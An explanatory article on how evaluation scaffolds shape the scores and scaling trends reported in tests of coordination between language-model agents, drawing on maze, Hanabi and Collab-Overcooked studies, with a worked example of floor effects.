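# Scaffold sensitivity in evaluations of coordination between language-model agents

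## What does a test of coordination between language-model agents measure?

Tests of coordination between language-model agents give two or more agents a shared goal and score how well they reach it together. Coordination here means choosing actions that fit together. The tasks are usually small and artificial, such as a cooking game, a card game, or a maze that neither agent can see in full. Researchers run these tests because developers increasingly deploy language models in groups, sometimes alongside models from other companies, and a model that does well alone may do badly with a partner. Researchers also want to know whether coordination improves as models become larger and more capable.

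Before a language model can take part in a coordination test, someone has to write its instructions and decide how its messages reach its partner, when it acts and how its text becomes moves in a game. These choices affect the score, sometimes a great deal.

### Model, agent and scaffold

A *model* is the trained network, which receives text and returns text. A *scaffold* is everything the evaluator puts around a model to make it an agent: prompts, turn-taking rules, message channel, memory, error handling and limits. Engineers often call it a "harness". An *agent* is the model and the scaffold together. The AI company Anthropic points out in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together.

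Tests with a single agent show how much the scaffold can change a score. ARC Prize, which organises the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on it with two scaffolds and reported the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with a scaffold that preserved the model's reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. OpenAI had described a similar jump for an earlier model in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). A test with two agents has more settings of this kind, because the evaluator must also decide how the agents communicate with each other.

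### One turn, from prompt to score

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) describes a maze test. A program draws a maze on a six-by-six grid, with walls in 30% of the cells and a typical solution of seven to nine steps. It then makes two copies and replaces about half of the cells in each with question marks, so the whole maze is visible only when the copies are combined. Each agent receives one copy. By this point, the evaluators have chosen how hard the maze is and what each agent knows.

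The prompt contains the agent's copy of the maze and two rules: both agents must agree on a move before it happens, and only one move can happen at a time. It also gives a phrase that ends the task. It doesn't name a leader or set a message format, which is also a choice, since the agents must settle both themselves.

The opening agent's model reads this text and returns a message, which might propose a step to the right and ask whether the partner's copy shows a wall there. The scaffold adds the message to the dialogue and passes it to the partner, whose model reads its own copy of the maze, the rules and the dialogue so far, and replies. If the partner agrees, the pair has made a move. The evaluators chose which agent opens, and they chose to show each agent every message but never the other's map. They also chose not to tell the pair when it walks into a wall. The dialogue ends when an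 agent writes the closing phrase or after 50 turns.

To score a pair, a separate model, gpt-4.1, first reads the transcript and extracts the moves the agents agreed on. A program then tries many readings of these moves against the true maze and uses the one most favourable to the pair, because one pair may count rows from the top and another from the bottom. If *a* is the length of the shortest route and *b* is the distance left to the goal from the last valid position, the score is (*a* − *b*)/*a*. A pair that stops two steps short on an eight-step route gets 0.75, and a pair that ends farther from the goal than it started gets a negative score.

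Even minor scaffold choices can affect the result. Davidson and colleagues found that Cohere's model command-a sometimes used the closing phrase too early, after hallucinating a success. Its score therefore partly reflects how it handles a stop signal, which has little to do with coordination.

### Role scripts, turn order and communication budgets

Some scaffold choices bear so directly on coordination that they need names of their own.

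A *role script* describes each agent's job and how to work with its partner. In a cooking game it might read: "You are the assistant. Fetch what the chef asks for, and tell the chef when it is on the counter." An agent with this script does not have to work out who does what. The maze test includes almost no instructions of this kind.

*Turn order* determines when each agent speaks or acts, and what it has seen by then. Suppose two agents stand at opposite ends of a narrow corridor. If they move simultaneously, both may enter and block each other. If they alternate, the second agent sees that the corridor is occupied and can wait. The models and the corridor are the same in both cases, but only simultaneous movement requires each agent to predict the other.

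A *communication budget* caps the messages, rounds or tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes) that agents may exchange. The maze test allows 50 turns. If a pair uses one message to propose each move and another to accept it, an eight-step route takes sixteen messages, plus any needed to discuss the map. With a cap of ten messages, that pair would fail however well its members understood each other.

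### Coordination, competence and willingness

A low joint score can mean that an agent could not do its own part, that it could have helped but did not, or that both agents were able and willing but their actions did not fit together. Only the last of these is strictly a failure of coordination. Davidson and colleagues describe a case in which two copies of the model grok-3 discussed a maze. One wrote positions as row and column without saying so, and the other read them as column and row. The misunderstanding was not immediately visible because the start and goal, at (1,1) and (5,5), look the same under either reading.

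To measure competence separately, the same researchers had each model solve mazes alone, once with the full map and once with two half-hidden copies of it. They then paired the model with a copy of itself and gave each agent one of the half-hidden copies. Most of the 32 models could at least partly solve the mazes alone, and nearly all did reliably worse in a pair. The drop from solving alone with both half-hidden copies to solving as a pair is a reasonable estimate of how much collaboration lowers performance, but the conditions differ in other ways too. A solo agent could review its proposed solution, while a pair worked through a long dialogue.

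Measuring willingness to cooperate requires a different design. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) put ten copies of a model in a game where each agent needs pieces of information that others hold. Agents lose nothing by sending a piece, and all are instructed to maximise the group's revenue. The researchers then automated one side of the exchange at a time. When a program fulfils every request, the agents only have to ask for the right pieces and submit finished tasks, so a low score points to poor competence. When a program makes every request, the agents mainly have to send what others ask for, so a low score points to poor cooperation. The scores below are percentages of what a simple program scores by always asking, sending and submitting.

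| Model | Agents do everything | Program fulfils requests | Program issues requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.9 | 94.9 | 15.2 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 92.1 | 17.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 80.3 | 90.7 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5 | 25.6 | 86.4 |

OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash both scored poorly without intervention, but for different reasons. The o3 agents could do the work but did not pass on information, while the Gemini agents shared information readily but did their own tasks badly. A joint score alone would not have revealed this difference.

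Automatic requests should remove an obstacle, but they cut o3-mini's score from 50.4% to 17.2%, even though its agents had answered about 95% of requests in the ordinary game. The automation probably changed how the agents behaved. If so, a diagnosis of unwillingness also depends on the scaffold.

### Self-play, cross-play and zero-shot coordination

What a coordination test measures depends on the choice of partner as much as on the choice of task. In *self-play*, a model works with a copy of itself. In *cross-play*, different models, or independently produced agents, work together. *Zero-shot coordination* means working with an unfamiliar partner without having practiced together or agreed on a strategy beforehand. Cross-play is a way to pair agents in a test, and it does not always require zero-shot coordination. For example, if two different models receive the same detailed role script,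 the script already specifies much of what unfamiliar partners would have to work out.

The problem comes from reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error from rewards. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one, and they earn a point if they pull the same one. Nothing distinguishes the levers, so the strangers can only choose at random, and their expected reward is 0.1. Suppose one lever is instead worth 0.9 points. Two strangers who choose at random among the other nine match one time in nine, for an expected reward of 0.11, but they earn 0.9 if both pull the 0.9-point lever because it is the only distinctive one. Agents that train in self-play never find this solution. They settle on a lever worth a full point, score perfectly with their training partner, and fail with an agent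 from a separate training run that settled on a different lever.

The same thing happened in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. Agents trained with one method averaged 23.97 out of 25 points with their training partners and 2.52 with agents from other runs of the same method. Hu and colleagues' remedy, other-play, randomly relabels the game during training without changing its rules (by swapping card colours, for instance), so that arbitrary conventions no longer help. It raised the average with agents from other runs to 15.32 and left the average with training partners almost unchanged.

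Language models usually enter these games without any training on them, so self-play has a weaker meaning here. The copies have not practised together, but they share whatever habits the model has. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, who study agents without instructions on how to coordinate, carry the older definitions over and score a pair of agents *i* and *j* as follows:

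$$J(i,j) = \frac{V_{ij} + V_{ji}}{2}$$

Each *V* is the expected joint score for one assignment of roles. In the first term, agent *i* takes role 1 and agent *j* takes role 2, and in the second term they swap. The expectation averages over chance events in the game and over the policies that the agents may produce, where a policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions from what it has seen.

Both seatings are necessary because roles are rarely equivalent. In the maze test, the roles differ only in who opens the dialogue, yet o3 and the weaker gpt-4.1-mini scored 0.77 when o3 opened and 0.62 when gpt-4.1-mini did. The cross-play score is the average, 0.695. If an evaluator ran only one seating, the pair's score would depend on an arbitrary assignment of roles, and a ranking of partners could change with it. Both scores are useful alongside the average because the average doesn't show how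 far apart they are.

*LLM-Coordination* (Agashe, Fan and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of language models on such games, including Hanabi and the kitchen game Overcooked. The agents did well in Overcooked, where the whole kitchen is visible, and poorly in Hanabi, where a player must work out what a partner's hint implies. In Hanabi, GPT-4-turbo scored 13.66 with a copy of itself, and 15.00 and 12.00 with two unfamiliar agents trained by reinforcement learning. In Overcooked, with partners trained to imitate human players, it matched or outscored most of the reinforcement-learning agents used for comparison. The researchers concluded that language models are robust to new partners. However, the samples were small, with three games per pairing in Hanabi and one trial from each starting position in Overcooked. The Hanabi partners' training was also designed to make their play easy for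 strangers to follow.

In Hanabi, the scaffold gave the model the rules, but it also had the model interpret the partner's last action before choosing its own, then check the chosen action for fatal errors. With both steps, GPT-4-turbo averaged 13.33 points in self-play. It averaged 10.33 without the interpretation step and 4.33 without either step. Removing both steps lowered the average by nine points, compared with five points for replacing GPT-4-turbo with GPT-4o.

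### Larger models or more agents

Researchers use "scaling" to mean either using larger or more capable models while keeping the number of agents the same, or adding agents. The two may have opposite effects. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, a study of 260 configurations that varied model capability and team structure, identifies a level of single-agent performance above which adding agents is unlikely to help. Better models may thus make a larger team less worthwhile. The finding does not show whether better models coordinate better within a team of fixed size. Here, a *scaling trend* is a regular change in score with model size or general capability.

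The score on a fixed set of tasks depends on both the model *m* and the scaffold *s*, so it can be written *S*(*m*, *s*). An evaluator who tests a small, a medium and a large model with one scaffold learns how *S* changes with *m* only for that scaffold. The usual conclusion, that larger models coordinate better, omits the scaffold, which is harmless if the trend is similar under any sensible scaffold. If the score rises with model size under one scaffold but stays flat under another, model size and scaffold *interact*, in the statistical sense that the effect of one depends on the other, and there is no single trend to report.

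Giving every model the same scaffold does not remove the difficulty, because the same prompt can suit one model better than another. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this about their own prompts. There is also no obviously correct scaffold to standardise on. A company that builds all the agents in a team can give them a detailed common script, but Hayler and colleagues note that independently developed agents are unlikely to share specialised scaffolding. A trend measured with such a script may hold for the company's team but not for independently developed agents.

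*The Influence of Scaffolds on Coordination Scaling Laws in LLM Agents* describes experiments with models of different sizes in *Collab-Overcooked* (2025), a benchmark of 30 cooking tasks for collaborating agents. Scores rose with model size in both self-play and cross-play when the prompts explained how to collaborate, but the trend did not hold when the prompts lacked that explanation.

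## Does coordination in Collab-Overcooked improve with model size?

Pairs of larger models complete the easier recipes in *Collab-Overcooked* far more often than pairs of smaller ones. On the hardest recipes, nearly every pair fails, whatever the size of its models. Haochen Sun, Shuwen Zhang and colleagues, who built the benchmark, found both patterns using a scaffold that includes detailed instructions on how to collaborate.

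### The kitchen

The benchmark adapts Overcooked-AI, a research version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks prepare orders in a small grid kitchen. In most Overcooked-AI layouts both agents can reach the same items, so one capable agent can often finish an order while its partner does little. Sun and colleagues prevented this by dividing the equipment between two separate areas and giving the recipe to only one agent.

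The agent with the recipe is the chef, who has a pot, an oven and the delivery point for finished food. The assistant has a chopping board, a blender and the dispensers for ingredients and dishes. Each agent can hold one item at a time, and they can pass items to each other only by putting them on a shared counter.

Collab-Overcooked has 30 recipes, five at each of six levels. The level depends on how many actions the assistant has to contribute. A boiled egg, at level 1, takes at least seven actions, two of them collaborative. A zucchini, green pea and onion patty, at level 6, takes at least 34, with 17 or 19 of them collaborative, depending on which of the paper's tables is used. Recipes at the same level follow the same workflow with different ingredients, which reduces the effect of a model's familiarity with a particular food but also means that the benchmark contains closer to six different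 tasks than thirty.

### Baked pumpkin soup, step by step

Baked pumpkin soup is a level 3 recipe. The pumpkin needs slicing, then three timesteps in the oven and three in the pot, after which the soup goes into a dish for delivery. Only the chef has the recipe, but only the assistant can reach the pumpkins and the chopping board.

In the ideal run, the chef first asks for pumpkin slices. The assistant takes a pumpkin from the dispenser, puts it on the chopping board, cuts it, picks up the slices and places them on the counter. The chef moves the slices to the oven and bakes them. Meanwhile, the assistant can fetch a dish and leave it on the counter, so it is ready when the chef finishes cooking the baked slices in the pot. The chef then fills the dish and delivers it. The chef performs nine actions and the assistant seven.

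When the chef's request omits a step, the outcome can depend on whether the assistant corrects it. In two sample runs, the chef asked the assistant to cut an ingredient but left out the step of putting it on the chopping board. In the run for a pumpkin and chickpea stew, the assistant added the missing step. In the run for an eggplant stew, it copied the request exactly, so the cut was impossible.

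### What the scaffold supplies

Each prompt to the model is about 2,000 tokens long. A rule-based program assembles it from fixed instructions and the current state of the kitchen. The model returns an analysis of the situation, a plan of action and an optional message.

| Part of the scaffold | What it supplies |
|---|---|
| Role script | The chef directs the work and assigns tasks to the assistant. The chef's prompt includes a usual workflow, from reading the recipe to delivery, and advice to work in parallel. |
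| Request format | The chef writes each action it wants from the assistant inside `request(...)` and adds a message in ordinary language. |
| Shared information | Each agent sees where both agents are, what the utensils and counter contain, and which actions its partner has planned. |
| Turn order | Agents speak one after the other until one writes an end marker or they reach a limit on rounds. They then make their plans, and the environment carries out their actions in sequence. |
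| Error handling | A program checks each action. If an action is invalid, the model receives an error message and tries again, up to a maximum number of attempts. |
| Memory | The prompt lists the agent's successful actions and lessons from its earlier mistakes. |
| Time limit | The pair has 1.5 times as long as the fastest possible solution takes. |

The kitchen itself determines part of the division of labour, since an agent without a chopping board cannot chop. Without the role script, the agents would still have to work out that the one with the recipe should lead, how much detail a request needs, and when to ask for the next item. The assistant might wait for instructions while the chef waited for an offer of help.

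The shared information also matters, because an agent that can read its partner's planned actions has less need to predict them. With the end marker and the fixed speaking order, the agents also don't have to work out when a conversation is over.

Error messages can turn a failed attempt into a successful run. *Beyond Task Success*, a later study in the same environment, covered three families of language models and compared their success with how they achieved it. High success often came with redundant actions, late or unanswered requests, and corrections from the program that checks actions. Prompts that encouraged agents to reason about what their partner knew or intended improved some measures but did not reliably remove these problems. Completing an order may therefore depend heavily on the checking program.

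### How the benchmark scores a pair

The success rate is the percentage of runs in which the pair delivers the correct food within the time limit. A pair that runs out of time one step before delivery scores zero, the same as a pair that never picks up an ingredient.

Sun and colleagues therefore also measure *progress completeness*, which gives partial credit. They wrote out the ideal sequence of actions for each agent and recipe, with alternatives where the order of steps can vary. They then compare an agent's actions with the best-matching sequence using the trajectory efficiency score:

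$$\text{TES} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)D}{m+\beta^2 n}$$

Here *m* is the number of actions in the ideal sequence and *n* is the number the agent took. *D* is the number of ideal actions the agent completed in the right order, counted from the first and stopping at the first one missing. The constant β, set to 0.95, controls how heavily the score penalises redundant actions. Progress completeness is the average of the two agents' scores.

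Suppose a pair making pumpkin soup runs out of time just after the chef starts the oven. The assistant has completed five of its seven actions and the chef three of nine, and neither has wasted an action. The assistant scores 0.83 and the chef 0.49, so progress completeness is about 66%, while the success rate for this run is zero.

Two further measures are *initiating capability*, the share of required collaborations in which an agent makes a request that would advance the task, and *responding capability*, the share in which the partner's response would do so. Most models with at least 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) were better at responding than at initiating. Sun and colleagues attribute this to how well the models follow instructions.

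Errors that have little to do with collaboration also affect these measures. In one sample run, the chef made a correct and complete request for chopped cauliflower. The assistant understood it but wrote `dispenser` instead of the required `ingredient_dispenser`. This made the first action invalid and blocked the rest of the plan, so the run counted as a failure to respond. A smaller model that makes more such errors will look like a worse collaborator even if it understands its partner.

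### How success changes with the time limit

A tight time limit penalises every unnecessary step, including a conversation that leads to a poor plan. Sun and colleagues varied the limit for OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama3.1-70B. GPT-4o failed most tasks when given only the optimal time, but completed most tasks at levels 1 to 4 when given 1.5 or 2 times as long. Extra time did not significantly help Llama3.1-70B with the more complex recipes.

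The researchers chose 1.5 because a limit of 2 required more computation and barely helped models weaker than GPT-4o. That is a reasonable compromise for a benchmark, but it affects comparisons between models. With no slack, GPT-4o loses much of the success that sets it apart from weaker models. On the harder recipes, the difference between GPT-4o and Llama3.1-70B probably depends on how much time the evaluator allows.

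### The original trend

The clearest evidence about size comes from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family of models. Sun and colleagues tested versions with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters (7B to 72B), pairing each model with a copy of itself. Models from one family have more in common than models from different companies, so size is a more plausible explanation for differences within the family.

The table gives success rates in per cent. The last two columns show how many percentage points success and progress completeness gain with each doubling of model size. The paper does not report these slopes. They come from fitting a straight line by least squares to its scores against the base-2 logarithm of the number of parameters.

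| Level | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B | Success, points per doubling | Progress, points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 32 | 64 | 78 | 21.4 | 10.6 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 44 | 64 | 20.7 | 17.8 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 14 | 5.0 | 11.3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 2.5 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 2.18 | 0 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |

At level 1, each doubling of model size adds about 21 points to the success rate across the four Qwen sizes. The increase per doubling is about the same for Llama3.1, whose success rate rises from 4% at 8B to 70% at 70B. With only two Llama sizes and four Qwen sizes, the agreement may be partly luck. The slope also applies only to the range tested, since the success rate cannot keep rising by 21 points per doubling as it approaches 100%.

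Each score comes from 50 runs, ten for each of five recipes, so one run is worth two percentage points. The 14-point difference between the 32B and 72B models at level 1 is seven runs. The 2.18% score at level 5 does not fit, because 50 runs can only produce multiples of 2%. It may be a misprint or come from a different number of runs, but it barely affects the slope.

At level 5, the success rate barely changes with model size, but progress completeness rises from 5.57% for the 7B model to 14.14% for 14B, 22.16% for 32B and 22.67% for 72B. The larger models got further through the recipe, or wasted fewer actions, without finishing it. There was almost no gain from 32B to 72B.

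### Is there a threshold?

Sun and colleagues conclude that there is "a clear emergent scaling threshold for low-level tasks". They mean that models with 8B parameters or fewer struggle even with simple recipes, while larger models do much better. In research on language models, an "emergent" ability is usually one that is absent in smaller models and appears in larger ones, often abruptly.

The Qwen results at level 1 look more gradual than that. Success rises by 24 points from 7B to 14B, by 32 from 14B to 32B and by 14 from 32B to 72B. The 7B model, which succeeds in only 8% of runs, already has a progress completeness of 44.79%. Level 2 fits the idea of a threshold better, because between 14B and 32B success jumps from 4% to 44% and progress completeness from 26.66% to 62.02%. With only four sizes, it is hard to tell a threshold from a steep but continuous rise. If there is a threshold,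 it also moves with recipe difficulty, so it is hard to describe as a property of the models alone.

The researchers also argue that larger models do no better on complex tasks, and that their gains on simpler ones come mainly from memorising patterns rather than reasoning. The first claim is right for the success rate but too strong for progress completeness. The scores do not establish the second, because bad reasoning is only one way to fail a long recipe. A model can also lose track of the kitchen, make a formatting error or run out of time.

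The recipes are not too hard to complete. Five pairs of volunteers did consistently well at all six levels with only ten seconds per timestep to think and communicate. They used a graphical interface that gave them the same information as the agents in a more convenient form. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, was the strongest model tested, but its performance declined markedly as the recipes became more complex. It also used 18.6 times as many tokens as GPT-4o.

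Longer recipes offer more opportunities for error, but this explains only part of the decline. GPT-4o succeeded in 94% of runs at level 1, which requires two collaborative actions. If each collaborative action carried the same independent risk of failure, GPT-4o would complete roughly two thirds of the level 5 recipes, which require 12 or 14, but it completed 2%. Sun and colleagues found that the same collaborative step was less likely to succeed late in a recipe than early in one. They suspect that the models keep track of context poorly and that training has biased them towards the early steps of a task. The time limit may also contribute, since a pair that makes mistakes early has less time for the final steps.

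Comparisons across families are harder to interpret. DeepSeek-V3, with 671B parameters, succeeded in 88% of runs at level 1, only ten points more than Qwen2.5-72B, but at level 3 it led by 56% to 14%. OpenAI's o1-mini fell from 70% at level 1 to 2% at level 2, while Qwen2.5-32B fell from 64% to 44%. Something other than general capability must have affected o1-mini's results, possibly a poor fit with the scaffold.

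All these figures come from an early version of the paper, whose main results table covers 10 models. The version published in November 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing, covers 13, so comparisons with *Collab-Overcooked* need to specify the version. The models are also old, but related tasks remain difficult for newer ones. In *DuoCook* (2026), a different test that requires agents to interpret images of the kitchen, GPT-6 Astra completed 35.0% of orders, with one run per kitchen.

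### What happens without instructions on how to collaborate?

Sun and colleagues gave every model the same collaboration instructions, so their results cannot show whether the trend depends on those instructions. *The Influence of Scaffolds on Coordination Scaling Laws in LLM Agents*, presented at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop on multi-turn interactions, addresses this question. The researchers note that many new benchmarks for language-model agents add a layer of prompts and rules to an older multi-agent game. They wanted to know how much this layer, rather than the models, determines success, and whether coordination follows scaling laws at all.

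Strictly, a scaling law is a formula that predicts performance from a quantity such as model size, but the term is often used loosely. Here, a positive scaling law means at least that larger models collaborate better. The researchers found one in both self-play and cross-play when the instructions were clear. Without such instructions, the models struggled to develop an effective method of their own, and the scaling laws no longer held. The abstract gives the direction of these results but no slopes, model names or numbers of runs, so readers cannot compare the size of the effect with the 21 points per doubling in the original benchmark.

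The cross-play result suggests that the scripted trend does not depend on habits shared by copies of the same model. But it is weak evidence about zero-shot coordination, because both partners had clear instructions.

Cross-play performance in Collab-Overcooked also depends on which model is the chef. The chef has to break down the recipe and make the requests, and initiating collaboration was the main weakness of most models in the original tests. A large chef with a small assistant may therefore do better than the reverse pairing. *Beyond Task Success* found that performance depended strongly on which models filled which roles. An average over both pairings could rise with model size even if nearly all the improvement came from making the chef larger.

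### Why might the instructions matter so much?

In the original benchmark paper, Sun and colleagues divided the prompts into sections and measured the model's attention weights, which determine how strongly it draws on each part of its input. Agents that initiated collaboration successfully had usually paid more attention to the collaboration rules, while unsuccessful attempts were associated with too much attention to the recipe. Agents responding to a partner failed when they relied heavily on the partner's instructions and neglected the rules and the state of the kitchen.

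The researchers then adjusted the weights in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B to resemble the successful cases and generated the outputs again. Performance on previously failed cases improved by 35% to 64%, and outputs that were already correct mostly stayed correct. This is evidence that how a model uses the rules and the rest of its prompt affects whether it collaborates well, but it doesn't show what would happen without the rules. Larger models may make better use of such rules, in which case removing the rules would reduce their advantage.

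The breakdown reported in the workshop study has two possible explanations. Larger models may be better at coordinating but need instructions to use that ability. Alternatively, they may be better mainly at following instructions, while the role script provides most of the coordination. Both explanations predict that scores rise with model size when instructions are clear, and that this trend is weaker without clear instructions. The difference matters most for independently developed agents without a common script, because larger models may improve their coordination little if the second explanation is right.

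Models score higher on responding than on initiating, which fits the second explanation fairly well. A chef has to judge what its partner needs to hear, whereas an assistant with a clear request can follow it. But initiating also requires the chef to plan the recipe, so a model could score badly because it plans poorly. The divided kitchen makes it hard to separate poor planning from poor judgment of the partner, because neither agent can complete a recipe alone. *Beyond Task Success* adds layouts in which either agent can finish by itself, so that one can examine whether collaboration saves effort when it is optional.

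### What the comparison leaves open

The two sets of results are good evidence that model size and scaffold interact in Collab-Overcooked, but they don't show which instruction is responsible. The original role script names a leader, describes a workflow, explains how to write requests and encourages parallel work. Any one of these might account for most of the effect. If the request format matters most, for example, the larger models' advantage may lie in writing precise commands. If the choice of a leader matters most, a single sentence in the prompt might be enough to restore the trend.

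Both studies also use one environment with an unusual structure. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that all their tasks consist of steps in a largely fixed order. Only one agent knows the recipe, so it is the obvious leader and has a lot to explain. Instructions on how to collaborate might matter less in tasks where both agents know the goal and can see what needs doing, and more in tasks where the agents have to agree on one of several equally good ways to divide the work.

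The word "breakdown" could describe quite different results. Without instructions, every model might score close to zero, as the Qwen models do at level 5 even with them. This would be a floor effect, where the test is too hard to reveal differences between models, and larger models might still be better at coordinating. If scores were well above zero but did not rise with size, the case that the trend depends on the instructions would be much stronger. An irregular pattern, with some medium-sized models ahead of larger ones, would instead suggest that particular models interpret the task differently. Progress completeness would help distinguish these cases, because it can detect improvement in pairs that never deliver a dish.

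## How can a scaffold create a scaling trend?

Scores on a coordination test can rise with model size even if larger models are no better at choosing how to work together. Larger models usually follow instructions more exactly and make fewer formatting mistakes. If a scaffold makes success depend on these skills, larger models will score higher, and this will look like better coordination.

### When the script makes the decisions

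A role script sets much of the division of work in advance, so the agents' score depends largely on how well they follow the script. If larger models follow the script better, they also score higher.

When a program carries out the decisions itself, the choice of model may make no difference. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) found this in ComtradeBench, a test in which a single agent collects trade records from an unreliable data service. The usual scaffold retried failed requests, went through all the pages, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Seven models submitted identical records and got identical scores. On the published leaderboard, Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a simple program with no language model scored 96.8.

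The researchers then gave these decisions to the models and compared the submitted records with the correct ones. This revealed large differences between models that the scaffold had hidden. On a task with duplicate records, four models still scored a perfect 1.0, but GPT-4o scored 0.4, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.

The zeros don't necessarily reflect bad decisions, though. GPT-4o-mini never submitted anything. In a related test, Llama-3.3-70B retrieved about 83% of the records when the scaffold wrote the final file, but submitted an empty set when it had to do everything itself. Without a scaffold, the model has to handle clerical tasks as well as decisions, and a weaker model may fail at the clerical tasks. Similarly, in a coordination test, an evaluator who deletes the collaboration instructions may also delete the explanation of how to write a request, and the agents may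 fail for that reason alone.

### Formats, retries and long prompts

A *parser* is the part of a scaffold that turns a model's text into an answer or a move. If the parser can't read the text, the model usually fails, even if the text contains a correct answer. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) shows that parsing failures can depend strongly on model size. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, a parser could not read 97.6% of the answers from the 1.7B version of EuroLLM, but this problem did not occur with the 9B version. An evaluator who marked unreadable answers wrong would see a huge improvement and could not tell how much of it came from being better at science. Larger models can also be harder to parse. On GPQA, a harder set of science questions, the parser failed on 4.9% of answers from Apertus 8B and 21.2% from Apertus 70B.

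Agents have more opportunities to make such mistakes because they write commands as well as answers. In *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models* (2026), models wrote small logic programs. Qwen3.5-9B wrote programs that the software could not parse in 12 of 19 samples, gpt-oss-20b did so in 1 of 24, and no frontier model did. Bozoğlan (2026), in *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent*, tested 39 open-weight models. Of 2,100 failures attributed to the models, 1,590 came from runs in which the model had already used at least one tool. Five changes to the server, with the same models and prompts, shifted the results of six models by 6 to 21 cells out of 30. Much of the apparent weakness of those six models came from the connection between model and software.

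Retries can favour larger models too, since an error message only helps a model that can use it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that all six small models tested became more likely to repeat a failed call after seeing it fail, mainly because they tended to copy the call from the transcript. The wording of the error message made little difference.

Small models benefit from some kinds of feedback. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) found that models with 1 to 3 billion parameters wrote better code when they received the results of running it, especially when the error report pointed to the faulty line. But larger models seem to recover from errors more reliably. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that planting errors in models' reasoning on mathematics problems reduced success by an average of 78.1% for models below 30B parameters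 and 41.7% for larger ones, excluding the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

Long prompts may also be harder for weaker models, which have to find the relevant rule among many others, but there is less evidence for this. *Feedback Over Form* cites earlier findings that small models often gain little from complex prompting, but complexity is not the same as length. Bozoğlan describes a memory problem with long contexts, in which one model reserved space for a window of 262,144 tokens and took up 51 GB on a 64 GB machine. In ordinary logs, its runs looked just like those of a model that was too slow.

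### Five handoffs

A small calculation shows how large these effects can be. Suppose two agents must complete five handoffs, and the whole task fails if any handoff fails. At each one, the agents have to write their commands in the right format, which they do with probability *f*. Without a script, they also have to choose the right division of work, which they do with probability *q*. If the handoffs are independent, the success rates are:

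$$S_{\text{script}} = f^5 \qquad\qquad S_{\text{no script}} = (fq)^5$$

In the table, *f* rises with model size, while *q* is 0.6 for every model. The numbers are invented.

| Model | Format-following (*f*) | Success when the script chooses | Success when the agents choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.50 | 3% | 0.2% |
| Medium | 0.75 | 24% | 1.8% |
| Large | 0.95 | 77% | 6% |

With the script, success rises from 3% with the small model to 77% with the large one. All of the improvement comes from formatting, since the large model is no better at choosing how to divide the work. If both agents must write a valid command at each handoff, the models differ much less in formatting accuracy than in overall success. Each agent in the small pair gets the format right 71% of the time, compared with 97% in the large pair.

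All-or-nothing scoring makes the rise look more sudden. Success rises by 21 points from small to medium and by 54 points from medium to large, even though format-following improves slightly less in the second step. If the evaluator let the agents attempt all five handoffs and counted the successes, the average with the script would rise gradually, from 2.5 to 3.75 to 4.75.

The script can also hide real progress. Suppose *q* rises from 0.6 in the small model to 0.9 in the large one. Without the script, success rises from 0.2% to 46%. With the script, success rises from 3% to 77% regardless of *q*, because the agents never make the choice that the large model is better at.

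### When a breakdown is a floor effect

In the original example, success without the script rises by only about six percentage points, compared with 74 with it. It would be natural to conclude that the scaling trend has broken down. But the large model succeeds about 25 times as often as the small one in both cases. Taking logarithms shows why:

$$\log S_{\text{no script}} = 5\log f + 5\log q$$

The first term is the logarithm of success with the script. The second is the same for every model because *q* is, so the two lines are parallel on a logarithmic scale. Model size increases success by the same proportion as it does with the script, but the scores are so close to zero that the improvement is hard to see.

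The difference between the models is even harder to see with a realistic number of runs. In 50 runs, the small model would succeed 0.12 times on average and the large one three times. A result of zero against three is compatible with no difference (*p* = 0.24 in Fisher's exact test). With ten runs, the large model would score zero more than half the time. The breakdown that *The Influence of Scaffolds on Coordination Scaling Laws in LLM Agents* reports could be a floor effect of this kind.

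A shorter task would avoid the floor. With a single handoff and no script, success would rise from 30% to 57%. Task length matters less if the agents choose the division of work only once. With five handoffs and one choice, success without a script would rise from 2% to 46%, so the trend would still be visible.

If the scores are accurate enough, comparing the two conditions can also separate the two skills. In the example, dividing the success rate without the script by the rate with it gives 0.078 for every model, and the fifth root of 0.078 is 0.6, the probability of choosing the right division of work. A ratio that rose with model size would suggest that larger models choose better. This comparison only works if the script doesn't affect how well models follow the format, which is doubtful if it includes examples of well-formed requests.

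The scale of measurement can thus determine whether the effect of size depends on the scaffold. The example has a large interaction in percentage points and none in ratios. In odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), the large model's advantage is 106-fold with the script and 26-fold without it. Percentage points are more useful to someone who wants working agents, because they reflect the number of tasks completed. Ratios are more useful here for finding out which ability has improved, because success is a product of the two abilities.

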